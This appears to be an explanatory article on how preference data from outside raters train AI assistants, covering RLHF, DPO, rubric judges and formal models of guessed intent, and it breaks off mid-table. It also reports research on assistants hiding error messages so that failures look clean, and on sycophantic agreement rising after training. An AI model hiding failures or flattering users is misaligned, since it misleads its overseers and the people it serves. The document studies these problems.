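# Training Assistants on Outside Raters' Judgements or on What the Requester Meant

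## How preference data are collected and who does the rating

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models, programs that first learn to predict text and are then trained to carry out requests. Researchers call this further training instruction tuning. Much of it depends on a person or another model comparing two or more answers to a request and picking the best one. The person who wrote the request, and who wants something from the answer, is the requester. The judge is usually an outside rater, a person or model that judges answers to a request it did not make.

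Suppose a tenant asks a model to "write an email to my landlord about the broken boiler" and it produces two drafts. The first is short and friendly, mentions the cold weather and asks when someone could come round. The second is a formal notice with a blank for the date the boiler failed, a deadline for the repair and a request for a written reply. The tenant needs the second because she has already phoned the landlord three times and wants a paper trail for a complaint to the council. An outside rater who sees only her request and the two drafts picks the first, because most people who write to a landlord about a boiler want it fixed and want to stay on good terms, and the friendly draft is ready to send.

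The request is underspecified, meaning that its wording leaves open something that decides which answer is best. The rater settled the open point with one reasonable reading, but it did not match the tenant's intent, which is what she wanted from the answer whether or not she said so. The rater was not careless, but lacked the context, meaning information beyond the wording, which here includes her phone calls and planned complaint. The choice still enters the training data as evidence that the friendly draft is the better answer.

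### From a rating to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in three steps. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a family of models based on its text predictor GPT-3.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers, called demonstrations, to a sample of requests (about 13,000 in this case), and the model learns to imitate them.

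The second step uses comparisons. The model produces several answers to each request and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one sitting yielded somewhere from 6 to 36 comparisons. Records of this kind are preference data, and each entry has three parts: the request x, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. The developers then train a reward model on them, a second model that takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number r. For each pair, training pushes down the loss

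−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. That value is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would choose the preferred answer over the other. If the two answers score the same, the estimate is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to about 2.13. Only the difference matters. With enough raters judging the same pair, the loss is smallest when the difference equals the log odds of their choices: if 80% of raters pick the friendly email, the best-fitting reward model scores it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, above the formal one.

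In the third step the developers optimise the assistant against these scores. The model answers a fresh request, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first step, because an assistant that chases the score without restraint finds answers that score well and are bad. What the assistant maximises, on average, is roughly

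r(x, answer) − β log(π(answer | x) / π₀(answer | x))

where π is the probability that the assistant being trained gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the model of the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In these formulas, the tenant's request x is her one sentence, the preferred answer is the friendly draft and the rejected answer is the formal one. No term represents the complaint to the council. If she had wanted the friendly draft, the record, the loss and the resulting update would have been the same. A reward model that fits its data perfectly therefore reproduces what raters choose when they see the wording. How far that falls short of what requesters want depends on how well raters guess their intent, and formal models of guessed intent make this relationship precise.

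Many developers now leave out the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, they fine-tune the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The loss keeps the same form, with β log(π(answer | x) / π₀(answer | x)) replacing r(x, answer). The inputs are still a request, two answers and a label showing which answer was preferred.

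### What OpenAI's raters knew

Few developers have described their human raters as fully as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an old system. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that mainly measured how well they handled sensitive material. Most of the requests they rated came from customers trying out OpenAI's models through a web interface. The contractors wrote some requests themselves, especially early on, when customers were not yet sending many instructions. For part of that early material, the same contractor wrote both an instruction and the answers to it, so nobody had to guess what the request meant, although it did not come from someone who needed the answers.

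For the customers' requests, raters were told to infer what the prompt's writer intended and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. The written guidelines for the final evaluations also instructed raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them with the task. Raters then judge as if they were the requester but without the requester's knowledge, so a contractor choosing between two emails about a boiler will think of her own landlord rather than the requester's.

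In the longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers acknowledged that the raters were not the users who wrote the prompts, so what a user intended could differ from what a rater thought the user intended "from only reading the prompt". They also acknowledged that raters could not see the contexts in which a prompt or an answer would be used. At one point they asked raters to mark answers as potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They kept the preference question, though for a request like the tenant's it requires much the same kind of speculation.

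Ouyang and colleagues found that their training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and that a separate group, who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%. The researchers called these rates quite high and compared them with the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. But the figures measure only how often outside raters agree with one another. If every contractor misread the boiler request in the same way, their agreement on it would be perfect even though the tenant got the wrong email.

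Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could predict the preferences of contractors they had not learned from, though this test, too, included no customers. They split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. This is good evidence that the models had not merely memorised a few raters' quirks.

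To save money, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, so the labels can't show where raters would have disagreed. Such disagreement might have served as a warning, because a request that divides raters can probably be read in more than one way.

The instruction to skip very unclear tasks is sensible, because a rating of an answer to an unintelligible request is close to noise, but it also removes comparisons on the requests where raters' guesses and requesters' intents should differ most. When the wording leaves the task wide open, the people who send it want very different things, so any single guess is wrong for many of them. The reward model still has to score answers to such requests. The 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning step carried no human labels, so no rater had removed the unclear ones, and the reward model's scores for those were extrapolated from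 clearer prompts. Skipping also reduces the number of cases in which a rater might have rewarded the assistant for asking a clarifying question.

The filter was loose, since raters flagged about 8% of the requests in the comparison data as ambiguous and evidently rated answers to them anyway. It also works only when the rater notices the ambiguity. Nobody would skip the boiler email, because it reads as a clear request. Skipping therefore removes many of the worst cases but keeps those where a rater confidently guesses wrong.

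The ratings are still useful. Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time, and on tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often (21% against 41%). GPT-3 frequently failed to attempt the task. An outsider can spot that failure without knowing anything about the requester, so outside ratings were a cheap and effective remedy while assistants were failing that way. The ratings become less informative once both answers are competent but follow different readings of the request.

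Ouyang and colleagues aligned their models to the *inferred* user intention "for simplicity" and said that more research was needed. They also listed other people whose views had shaped the result, including the researchers who wrote the rating instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. There is a separate dispute about whose judgement should count.

### Who interprets the request now

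In the training recipes developers published in 2025 and 2026, models and programs do much of the work that OpenAI's contractors did. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open model OLMo 2, describes a sequence that several later models share. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the assistant earns its reward by passing an automatic check. Who or what interprets the request differs from stage to stage, and sometimes nothing does.

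The requests have changed too. OLMo 2's developers started from existing instruction datasets, then added large numbers of synthetic requests, which a model wrote to suit invented personas. A synthetic request has no requester whose intent a rater could miss, so the rater can assess at most whether the answer suits some plausible person who might have written it.

An LLM judge, a large language model that serves as the outside rater, now often compares answers in place of people. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025), on a small multilingual model, describes using a larger model to score candidate demonstrations from 0 to 5 and filtering them by score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), LLM judges supplied the entire reward for assistants trained on about 117,000 user instructions. To get a finer signal than a whole-number grade, the researchers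 averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, a judge that puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 5 gives a 4.4. This is more precise than a contractor's ranking, but the extra decimal reflects the judge's uncertainty about the grade and adds no information about what the requester meant.

When an LLM acts as the judge, it interprets the request, and the developer decides what it should look for in an answer. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the developer's criteria unusually directly. For general-purpose tasks, the reward comes from models that evaluate answers by "Kimi's internal value criteria", which include helpfulness, contextual relevance, an appropriate level of detail and strict instruction following. Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria for different kinds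 of task, partly to stop the assistant from exploiting any one of them. An appropriate level of detail is a good criterion, but the judge has to work out from the conversation whom the detail should be appropriate for.

Some preference pairs are labelled without anyone judging the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the roughly 260,000 pairs used in the DPO stage of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. A GPT model judged 125,000 of them, and 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. For the other 125,000, a large model wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one, and the label depended only on which model wrote the answer. The larger model surely writes the better answer on average, but for nearly half the pairs no person or model considered what the request was for. The labelling rule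 also affected the trained model's behaviour. The rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with users at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled after the DPO stage, and training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training only on the pairs labelled by model size.

Judges can also check answers against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, gives the usual form. Each question x has its own list of weighted items r₁, r₂, …, and the reward combines the judge's verdicts on the items according to their weights. Rubrics are attractive because concrete items leave less room for a judge's arbitrary preferences and produce similar scores from one run to the next. Whoever writes the rubric decides what the request meant before any judging begins, and the judge applies that decision to every answer.

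For *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark of rubric quality, human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items per request, based only on the instruction and before seeing any answers. They could include implicit requirements. In the paper's example, a walking tour for the elderly implies rest breaks and accessible routes. This inference is sound and most requesters would be grateful for it, but it is still a guess from the wording, and it would be wrong for a club of retired hillwalkers.

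Increasingly, a model writes the rubric, the list of items used to judge an answer. The instructions researchers give these models show how little information they get about the requester. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), the model receives only the prompt and a set of candidate answers, although its items must tie to what the user asked. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) instructs the model to write items that are "broadly reusable whenever possible" and to leave out unnecessary topic-specific details. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) requires every item to be assessable in isolation, without external context. There are good engineering reasons for all of this. The last rule still allows items that reflect the requester's situation. A model that knew about the complaint to the council could write the self-contained item "sets a deadline and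 asks for a written reply", but it doesn't have that information.

Once a rubric is written, it is hard to correct. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) lets a model base a rubric item on an explicit requirement, an "inferred task requirement" or a likely failure, then tells the judge to use only the rubric as its checklist. If the model infers that an email to a landlord should be friendly, the judge has no item under which to credit a formal draft, even if it would otherwise have rated that draft well. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes more generally that a rubric that misses an important requirement or includes an irrelevant one can produce a misleading reward, even when the written feedback reads well.

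How often that happens is less clear. *C2* (2026) compared 80 rubrics from an untrained rubric writer with 80 from one trained to sharpen the distinction between good and bad answers. The researchers, who didn't know which rubrics were which, found requirements beyond the scope of the prompt in 10 of the first group (12.5%) and 15 of the second (18.8%). With numbers this small, the increase may be chance, though the researchers' explanation that a writer under pressure to separate two answers will sometimes invent a reason is plausible. Both rates also depend on the researchers' own view of what each prompt covered, and they were outside raters too.

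Training against rubrics raises rubric scores, at least for a while. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria each and a Gemini model as judge. The mean score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell back. A check with a different judge pointed the same way but was inconclusive. The scores depend on how the experts interpreted the requests and how the judge interpreted the experts' criteria. The run did not measure whether people who might send such prompts would be better served.

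Automatic checks leave the least to interpret, and they suit tasks whose results a program can verify. Moonshot's page on an earlier model, Kimi K2, gives mathematics and competition coding as typical examples, and lists research reports among the tasks developers usually consider unsuitable. The last stage of training for Trillion 7B used 10,000 prompts, mostly school and competition mathematics problems with known answers. Whoever wrote each problem decided in advance how to read it, and a sum can hardly be read a second way, although a pupil might want a hint rather than the solution. For the boiler email, a program could confirm that a draft stays under 150 words and mentions the boiler, but both drafts would pass.

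## What formal models predict when a rater guesses the intent

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple model of the position the tenant's rater was in. The requester starts with an intent i, then writes a prompt x that reveals part of it. Each possible answer y has a utility u(i, y), a number for how well it serves that intent. Because utility depends on the intent and not on the wording, two people who send the same prompt can get very different value from the same email.

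The rater sees only x, infers an intent from it and votes as someone with that intent would. The votes are noisy. Given an intent i, the rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(u(i, y₁) − u(i, y₂))

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, applied here to real differences in utility rather than to scores.

A sound inference from x needs to take account of how common each intent is, p(i), and how often people with that intent would write this prompt, p(x | i). Bayes' rule combines them:

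p(i | x) = p(x | i) p(i) / Σ p(x | j) p(j)

where the sum runs over all intents j. Suppose that half the tenants who want help with a boiler email need a friendly note and half need a formal notice. Of those who need the note, 70% write just the one bare sentence. Only 30% of those who need the notice do so, because the rest mention their complaint. Then 70% of the people who send the bare sentence want the friendly note.

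Pitis and colleagues value an answer y to a prompt x by averaging its utility over the possible intents i behind the prompt, weighted by each intent's probability given the prompt: u(x, y) = Σ p(i | x) u(i, y). They suggest that this expected utility is a reasonable standard for an ideal rater.

### Splitting the error in two

A reward model can be wrong about who is asking or about what that person would prefer. Pitis and colleagues separate these errors by introducing a context z, such as "the tenant is preparing a complaint", and assuming that contexts divide all intents into non-overlapping groups. For a given pair of answers to a prompt x, let Δ_z be the true difference in utility in context z and Δ̂_z the reward model's estimate of it. Let p(z | x) be the true share of requesters in context z and p̂(z | x) the share built into the reward model. The true overall difference is Δ = Σ p(z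 | x) Δ_z, and the reward model's estimate is Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z | x) Δ̂_z.

Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract the mixed term Σ p(z | x) Δ̂_z. Rearranging gives

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z | x) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p(z | x) − p̂(z | x))

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

On the right-hand side, the first sum is the error about preferences once the context is known. The second is the error about the context, weighted by how much each context matters to the choice. If there is one true context c and the reward model assigns all its probability to a guess ĉ, the bound becomes |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|. A wrong guess adds nothing to the bound when it doesn't change the comparison. For example, mistaking a complaining tenant for a friendly one does no harm if the two drafts differ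 only in a spelling mistake.

Pitis and colleagues argue from this that if a model judges well once it knows the context, its remaining problem is mostly missing context. Annotators might then help more by describing the context than by ranking more answers. The researchers also built data in which changing the context reverses the preference, to test whether models do judge well once they know it.

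The inequality follows from algebra alone, so it cannot show which error is larger in practice. The division between the two errors also depends on how specific the contexts are. With no added context, the whole problem is predicting preferences from the prompt. If a context instead read "the preferred response is the formal draft", predicting the preference would be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as writing the answer.

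### One request and two readings

The boiler request has a friendly reading, A, with probability 0.7, and a formal reading, B, with probability 0.3. The friendly draft, a, is worth 1 under A and 0 under B, and the formal draft, b, is worth the reverse. The assistant could also ask a clarifying question, q, before drafting: "Is this your first message, or do you need a record for a complaint?" In this example, q is worth 0.8 under both readings, because it leads to the right email but takes an extra exchange.

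The question, q, has the highest expected utility at 0.8, followed by the friendly draft, a, at 0.7 and b at 0.3. A rater who weighed both readings would therefore choose q. If each rater instead imagines just one tenant, friendly with probability 70% and complaining with probability 30%, and always votes for the response that suits that tenant better, then 70% of raters prefer a to q, because a has a utility of 1 under the friendly reading and q has 0.8. If every rater adopts the likelier reading, a beats q every time.

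Now suppose the true shares are 0.3 and 0.7, perhaps because most tenants try a phone call before turning to an assistant. The raters don't know this and still assume 0.7 and 0.3, so their votes are unchanged and still favour a, which is now worth only 0.3 on average.

These votes go wrong in three ways that call for different remedies:

- A wrong belief is a mistaken estimate of what requesters want, such as 70/30 when the truth is 30/70.
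- Collapse happens when all the raters settle on one reading and the others that the wording allows drop out of the data.
- Pooling is the adding up of votes that record which answer won but not by how much. A tenant who needs the friendly note gains 0.2 from a over q and a tenant who needs the notice loses 0.8, yet each has one vote.

A wrong belief about the shares enters the bound of Pitis and colleagues directly, through its context term. With true shares of 30/70, the formal draft is better than the friendly one by 0.4 on average. A reward model that is exactly right about what each kind of tenant prefers, but has shares of 70/30 built in, scores the friendly draft 0.4 higher instead. The error is 0.8, all of it from the context term (1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4). Collapse also enters through this term, as a share of 100% where the true share is 70%. The bound has no separate term for pooling.

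If requesters rate the answers themselves, nobody has to guess the intent. Each tenant judges by a single reading, which is correct because it is her own. If 30% of tenants want the friendly draft and 70% want the formal one, the formal draft beats both the friendly draft and the question in 70% of votes. The winner is then worth 0.7 rather than 0.3, but the question, worth 0.8, still loses. Using requesters' own pooled votes therefore removes the errors from wrong belief and collapse, but not the error from pooling.

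| True shares (A/B) | Who votes, and how | Top answer | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | Raters weigh both readings | q | 0.8 |
| 70/30 | Raters each sample one reading | a | 0.7 |
| 70/30 | Raters all adopt A | a | 0.7 |
| 70/30 | Requesters judge for themselves | a | 0.7 |
| 30/70 | Raters weigh both readings, assuming 70/30 | q | 0.8 |
| 30/70 | Raters each sample one reading, assuming 70/30 | a | 0.3 |
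| 30/70 | Raters all adopt A | a | 0.3 |
| 30/70 | Requesters judge for themselves | b | 0.7 |

In the table, raters who weigh both readings do better than the requesters' own pooled votes, even when they misjudge the shares. This is awkward for anyone who wants to replace outside raters with requesters. These raters all vote the same way, so pooling their votes loses nothing, and the question remains the best response for any share of A between 20% and 80%. Whether real raters work like this is an empirical matter. Pitis and colleagues think that most rating involves a spread of possible intents rather than a single one, though OpenAI's guidelines for its contractors seem to encourage them to imagine a single requester.

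### Why reward models follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain what training does with such votes. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences the votes but does not reach the reward model as input, and the reading each voter had in mind is a clear case. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison:

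BC(y) = (1/n) Σ p(y beats y′)

The sum runs over all n answers, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win. When voters each sample one reading at 70/30, the counts are

- a: (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 ≈ 0.63
- q: (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.50
- b: (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ 0.37

The friendly draft comes first and the question second, the reverse of their order by expected utility.

If an answer wins more comparisons in the data than the reward model predicts, raising its score reduces the loss. The proof uses the fact that the loss is therefore lowest when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores). An answer with more wins needs a higher score to meet this condition. In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for a, 0 for q and −0.58 for b. They predict that a beats q 64% of the time and beats b 76% of the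 time. Both true figures are 70%. No set of three scores can reproduce all the votes, but each answer's predicted total matches its actual total.

No training method could fix this using the same votes alone. Suppose the clarifying question were worth 0.6 under both readings instead of 0.8. Tenants who need the friendly note would still prefer a to q, and tenants who need the notice would still prefer q to a, so every vote would be the same. But the best answer would now be a. Any method that uses only the votes must give the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general version for noiseless votes, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to anonymous votes under any continuous model of choice. The same problem arises when comparing assistants across prompts.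 *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with a case in which one assistant is better on one prompt and a second assistant is better on another. Comparisons cannot determine which is better overall, but statements of how much people would pay for the better answer can.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and expected utility give the same ranking if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every answer. The boiler example breaks that condition, since the value of each draft varies between 0 and 1 while the value of the question stays at 0.8. Underspecified requests will often break it too, because the missing detail determines which answer is good and which is useless.

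Pooling can favour a cautious compromise as well as work against one when votes don't record how strong each preference is. Shirali and colleagues give a case with three equally common types of user. One strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones and one slightly prefers medium length. The Borda count puts the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average value.

### The effect of rival answers and noisy votes

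The Borda count also depends on which answers raters compare. Suppose the example also includes two poor formal drafts, each worth 0 under A and 0.5 under B. The question beats both under either reading, while the friendly draft beats them only under A. Averaged over each answer's four rivals, the question now wins 75% of the time and the friendly draft still wins 70%, so the question ranks first even though the tenants and the good answers haven't changed. Raters who all adopt A would still put the friendly draft first, so collapse now causes an error that the Borda count alone would not.

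Shirali and colleagues tested for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed in 306 questions (20%), and the top option changed in 136. The rates may differ for chatbot answers. But developers usually compare answers from their own models, so changing the model changes which answers each one is compared with.

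The example has so far assumed that voters always pick the option they prefer, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Under the vote rule of Pitis and colleagues, a tenant who would gain 0.2 from the friendly draft picks it over the question only 55% of the time, and a tenant who would lose 0.8 rejects it 69% of the time. If 70% of tenants are the first kind and 30% the second, the question gets 52% of the votes and also wins on Borda count. Noise helps because people with more at stake vote more consistently, so the totals partly reflect how strongly people prefer one option to the other.

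In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much protection this gives. They multiply the difference in utility by a factor k before applying σ, so a larger k makes each person more likely to pick the answer that is better for them. In the boiler example, the question wins until k reaches about 5.7, and the friendly draft wins above that. At that threshold, someone with 0.2 to gain picks the better answer 76% of the time.

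They measure the damage as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method picks. For the boiler request with decisive votes this is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, a modest loss. Their results concern the worst possible population of users, who vote for themselves. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

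on some population, which is about 2.5 at k = 5. The worst case for the Borda count is roughly k or more, and at most on the order of k². Once training also penalises drift from the starting model, as it normally does, the worst case for standard methods can grow exponentially with k. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps it near k/2 by choosing the mix of answers that holds up best against any rival. It would not rescue the clarifying question here, because with decisive votes the friendly draft beats every rival head to head.

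### What richer votes can reveal

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous votes between two options cannot reveal why raters disagree. Suppose 70% of votes go to the friendly draft. All the raters might lean towards it but vote with some noise. Or 70% of them might always prefer it and 30% always prefer the other draft. Or 60% might think neither draft is better and toss a coin, while the other 40% choose the friendly one. These cases call for different responses (averaging out the noise, personalising the answer, or asking), but the vote totals are identical.

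Two additions to the voting procedure distinguish them. Letting raters abstain identifies the raters who would otherwise choose at random. Asking the same rater twice separates noise from lasting disagreement. A rater never contradicts herself if the disagreement is lasting, but with pure noise she does so 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), as often as two different raters contradict each other. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data built to match their theorems.

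The repeat test measures whether raters are stable, which matches the spread of intents only if the raters are the requesters. This makes the test less suitable for guessed intents than for raters' own tastes. When requesters differ in what they mean, a rater who samples a fresh reading each time contradicts herself, so the test would class her votes as noise. If all the raters adopt A instead, their votes are perfectly consistent, even though the requesters still differ.

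Much the same applies to the detection method of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Their modified reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, and a wide range signals hidden context. They trained it on a mix of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without marking which were which. The share of variation explained by the visible text fell to 0.53, from 0.89 and 0.77 when they trained on each set alone. So the method can detect an unrecorded mixture of standards if the mixture affected the votes, but not after collapse, when the votes no longer contain a mixture.

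Records of who voted also help. Shirali and colleagues show that linking just two votes by the same person makes it possible to estimate how widely preferences vary, and so to correct DPO approximately. If every type of user labels every pair, a version of DPO can learn the true average preference, but with more than three types any such version must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They tested the idea by training on simulated users who preferred answers of different lengths. Agreement with the true average preference rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. Discarding the pairs that divide users is a serious drawback for underspecified requests, because those pairs are the informative ones.

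### Raters who know less than the assistant

Assistants increasingly have context that raters lack, such as a user's earlier conversations. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models raters who see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest and compare behaviours by their expected value under that belief. In the model, developers train the assistant as though the raters had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, this training favours the behaviour that looks best to the raters.

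The researchers prove that if such behaviour is not truly the best, it must show at least one of two faults when compared with truly optimal behaviour that the training would pass over. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the assistant by more, which makes it look better. In overjustification, raters underestimate it by less, but its real performance falls. In the researchers' examples, an assistant installing software may hide error messages so that a failed installation looks clean, or produce long, unwanted logs to prove that it did the work. "Deceptive" here describes the raters' error, and the definition does not require any intent from the assistant.

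Suppose the assistant in the boiler example can see from earlier conversations which email each tenant needs. The raters see only the one-sentence request, and believe there is a 70% chance that the tenant needs the friendly draft and a 30% chance that they need the formal one. Giving every tenant the right draft is worth 1, but the raters value it at 0.7 when the draft is friendly and 0.3 when it is formal, an average of 0.58. They value asking everyone the clarifying question at 0.8, so training favours asking even though the assistant already knows the answer. Under these definitions, asking is then a case of overjustification. If the assistant cannot ask, training favours the friendly draft for everyone, and the raters overestimate its value whenever the tenant needed the formal one.

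Knowing what the raters believe helps in inferring the true values but isn't always enough. A rater's judgement of the friendly draft depends on 0.7 × u(A, a) + 0.3 × u(B, a). This is 0.7 whether the two values are 1 and 0 or both 0.7, so the votes are the same for a draft that is perfect for some tenants and useless to others as for one that is fairly good for all. Lang and colleagues describe the general case, in which the votes fix the true values only up to a constant and any change that averages to zero under every belief the raters might hold. When no such ambiguity remains, a small mistake about the raters' beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Training that allowed for the raters' limited view found the best behaviour in three of four toy experiments, and ordinary training found it in none. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025)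 develops formal models of evaluators' beliefs further.

### What no label can teach

The assistant chooses an answer with probability π(y | x), so two tenants who send the same sentence about the boiler get the same odds of each answer if the model sees nothing else about them. Better votes can improve those odds, but they cannot teach the model to give one tenant the friendly draft and the other the formal notice. Even if the requesters rated the answers perfectly, including how much better one is than another, the model would learn at most to give the answer with the highest average value. That average is 0.8 in the example, whereas an assistant that knew each tenant's intent would reach 1.

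Randomising to match the shares would lower the score. An assistant that sent the friendly draft 70% of the time and the formal one 30% would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, compared with 0.7 for always sending the friendly one. Gaining the missing 0.2 requires more information about what the tenant wants. The tenant could write more, the developer could supply the tenant's history, or the assistant could ask, which is why some researchers now train assistants with rewards for useful questions. Labels matter again once the new information is part of the input, because the model can then learn which preferences go with which information.

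### What the results depend on

Every comparison of average worth here assumes one tenant's 0.8 means the same as another's. Gölz and colleagues put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Shirali and colleagues show that a weighted average is the only way to combine types that gives a consistent training target, but they regard the choice of weights as a social and political question. Someone who thinks a failed complaint to the council matters far more than a stiff email to a landlord would use different numbers and might get a different winner.

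The error bound requires a reward model whose scores break down into contexts and preferences within them. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that standard training never learns such a breakdown, so they assume it. The Borda theorem requires unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. When Shirali and colleagues drop the even sampling, the ranking changes with the sample. Real reward models also generalise, so votes on thousands of other emails affect the score of this one. That could reduce the fault or spread it to requests that were clear.

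Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with fixed values, and their theorem on the two faults requires that events fully determine what the evaluator sees. Raters also don't know how the assistant behaves, which matters because if they knew exactly and reasoned perfectly, its behaviour would look as good as it is. A rater who knew that the assistant had read the tenant's history could take a formal draft as a sign that she needed one. The researchers call such exact knowledge and perfect reasoning unrealistic.

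The limit on identical requests holds without these assumptions, for any kind of rating and any training method, as long as the assistant's answer depends only on its input and chance.

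## Comparisons between requesters and people who only read the request

The formal models describe what happens when outside raters guess wrong, but not how often they do. To measure this, researchers need the requester and an outside rater to judge the same results. Web search researchers made such comparisons first, because search companies also pay people to judge results for other people's queries. A query is often only a few words long, so it can leave out even more than the boiler request does.

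An outside rater may not know what the requester meant, may lack expertise in the subject, or may lack only the experience of having used the system. The studies differ in what their raters lacked, and this probably explains some of the differences in their results.

### Searchers and hired judges

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge on a test collection, a fixed set of topics and documents that researchers use to compare search engines. "Gold" judges were experts in the task and had set the search topics. "Silver" judges were experts but had not set the topics, so they lacked first-hand knowledge of the intent behind them. "Bronze" judges lacked both that knowledge and the expertise.

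Agreement between the three groups was low. According to the summary in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013), the gold judges agreed more with the silver judges than with the bronze ones. Expertise therefore seems to make up for part of what an outsider doesn't know about the topic-setter's purpose.

Replacing one group of judges with another changed the search systems' scores and rankings by small but consistent amounts. Bailey and colleagues apparently found it hard to decide how much this mattered, because two versions of their abstract give different conclusions. They write in one version that bronze judges may not be able to substitute for the others, but in the version that the US standards institute NIST lists under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), they write that bronze judges may be able to, with some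 caution. They prefer gold judges in both versions.

Chouldechova and Mease studied searches that people had made for personal reasons. Over 19 weeks, they asked paid assessors in the United States to pick queries from their own Google histories, and collected 23,530. In each of six experiments, an assessor saw a query above two sets of ten results and chose the set they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query". The researchers assigned each query to its owner and to five other assessors from the same pool. Nothing on the screen marked a query as the assessor's own. The other five did not know the owner's intent and often lacked the owner's background knowledge, and the design does not separate the effects of these two differences.

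To know which set was better, the researchers deliberately made one set worse in five of the experiments, on the principle that Google's own ranking is on average better than any reshuffled version of it. Choosing the better set scored +1, no preference scored 0 and choosing the worse set scored −1. Owners had a higher mean score than outsiders in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The table gives the smallest number of judgements that would have established which set was better.

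| How the worse set differed | Owners | Outsiders | Significant difference between owners and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results 2 to 10 came from much further down Google's list | 19 | 24 | Yes |
| Two results near the top swapped places with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | Yes |
| Google's 11th and 12th results moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | No |
| One weaker result moved into fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | No |
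| The results were for the query with its third word removed | 24 | 43 | Yes |

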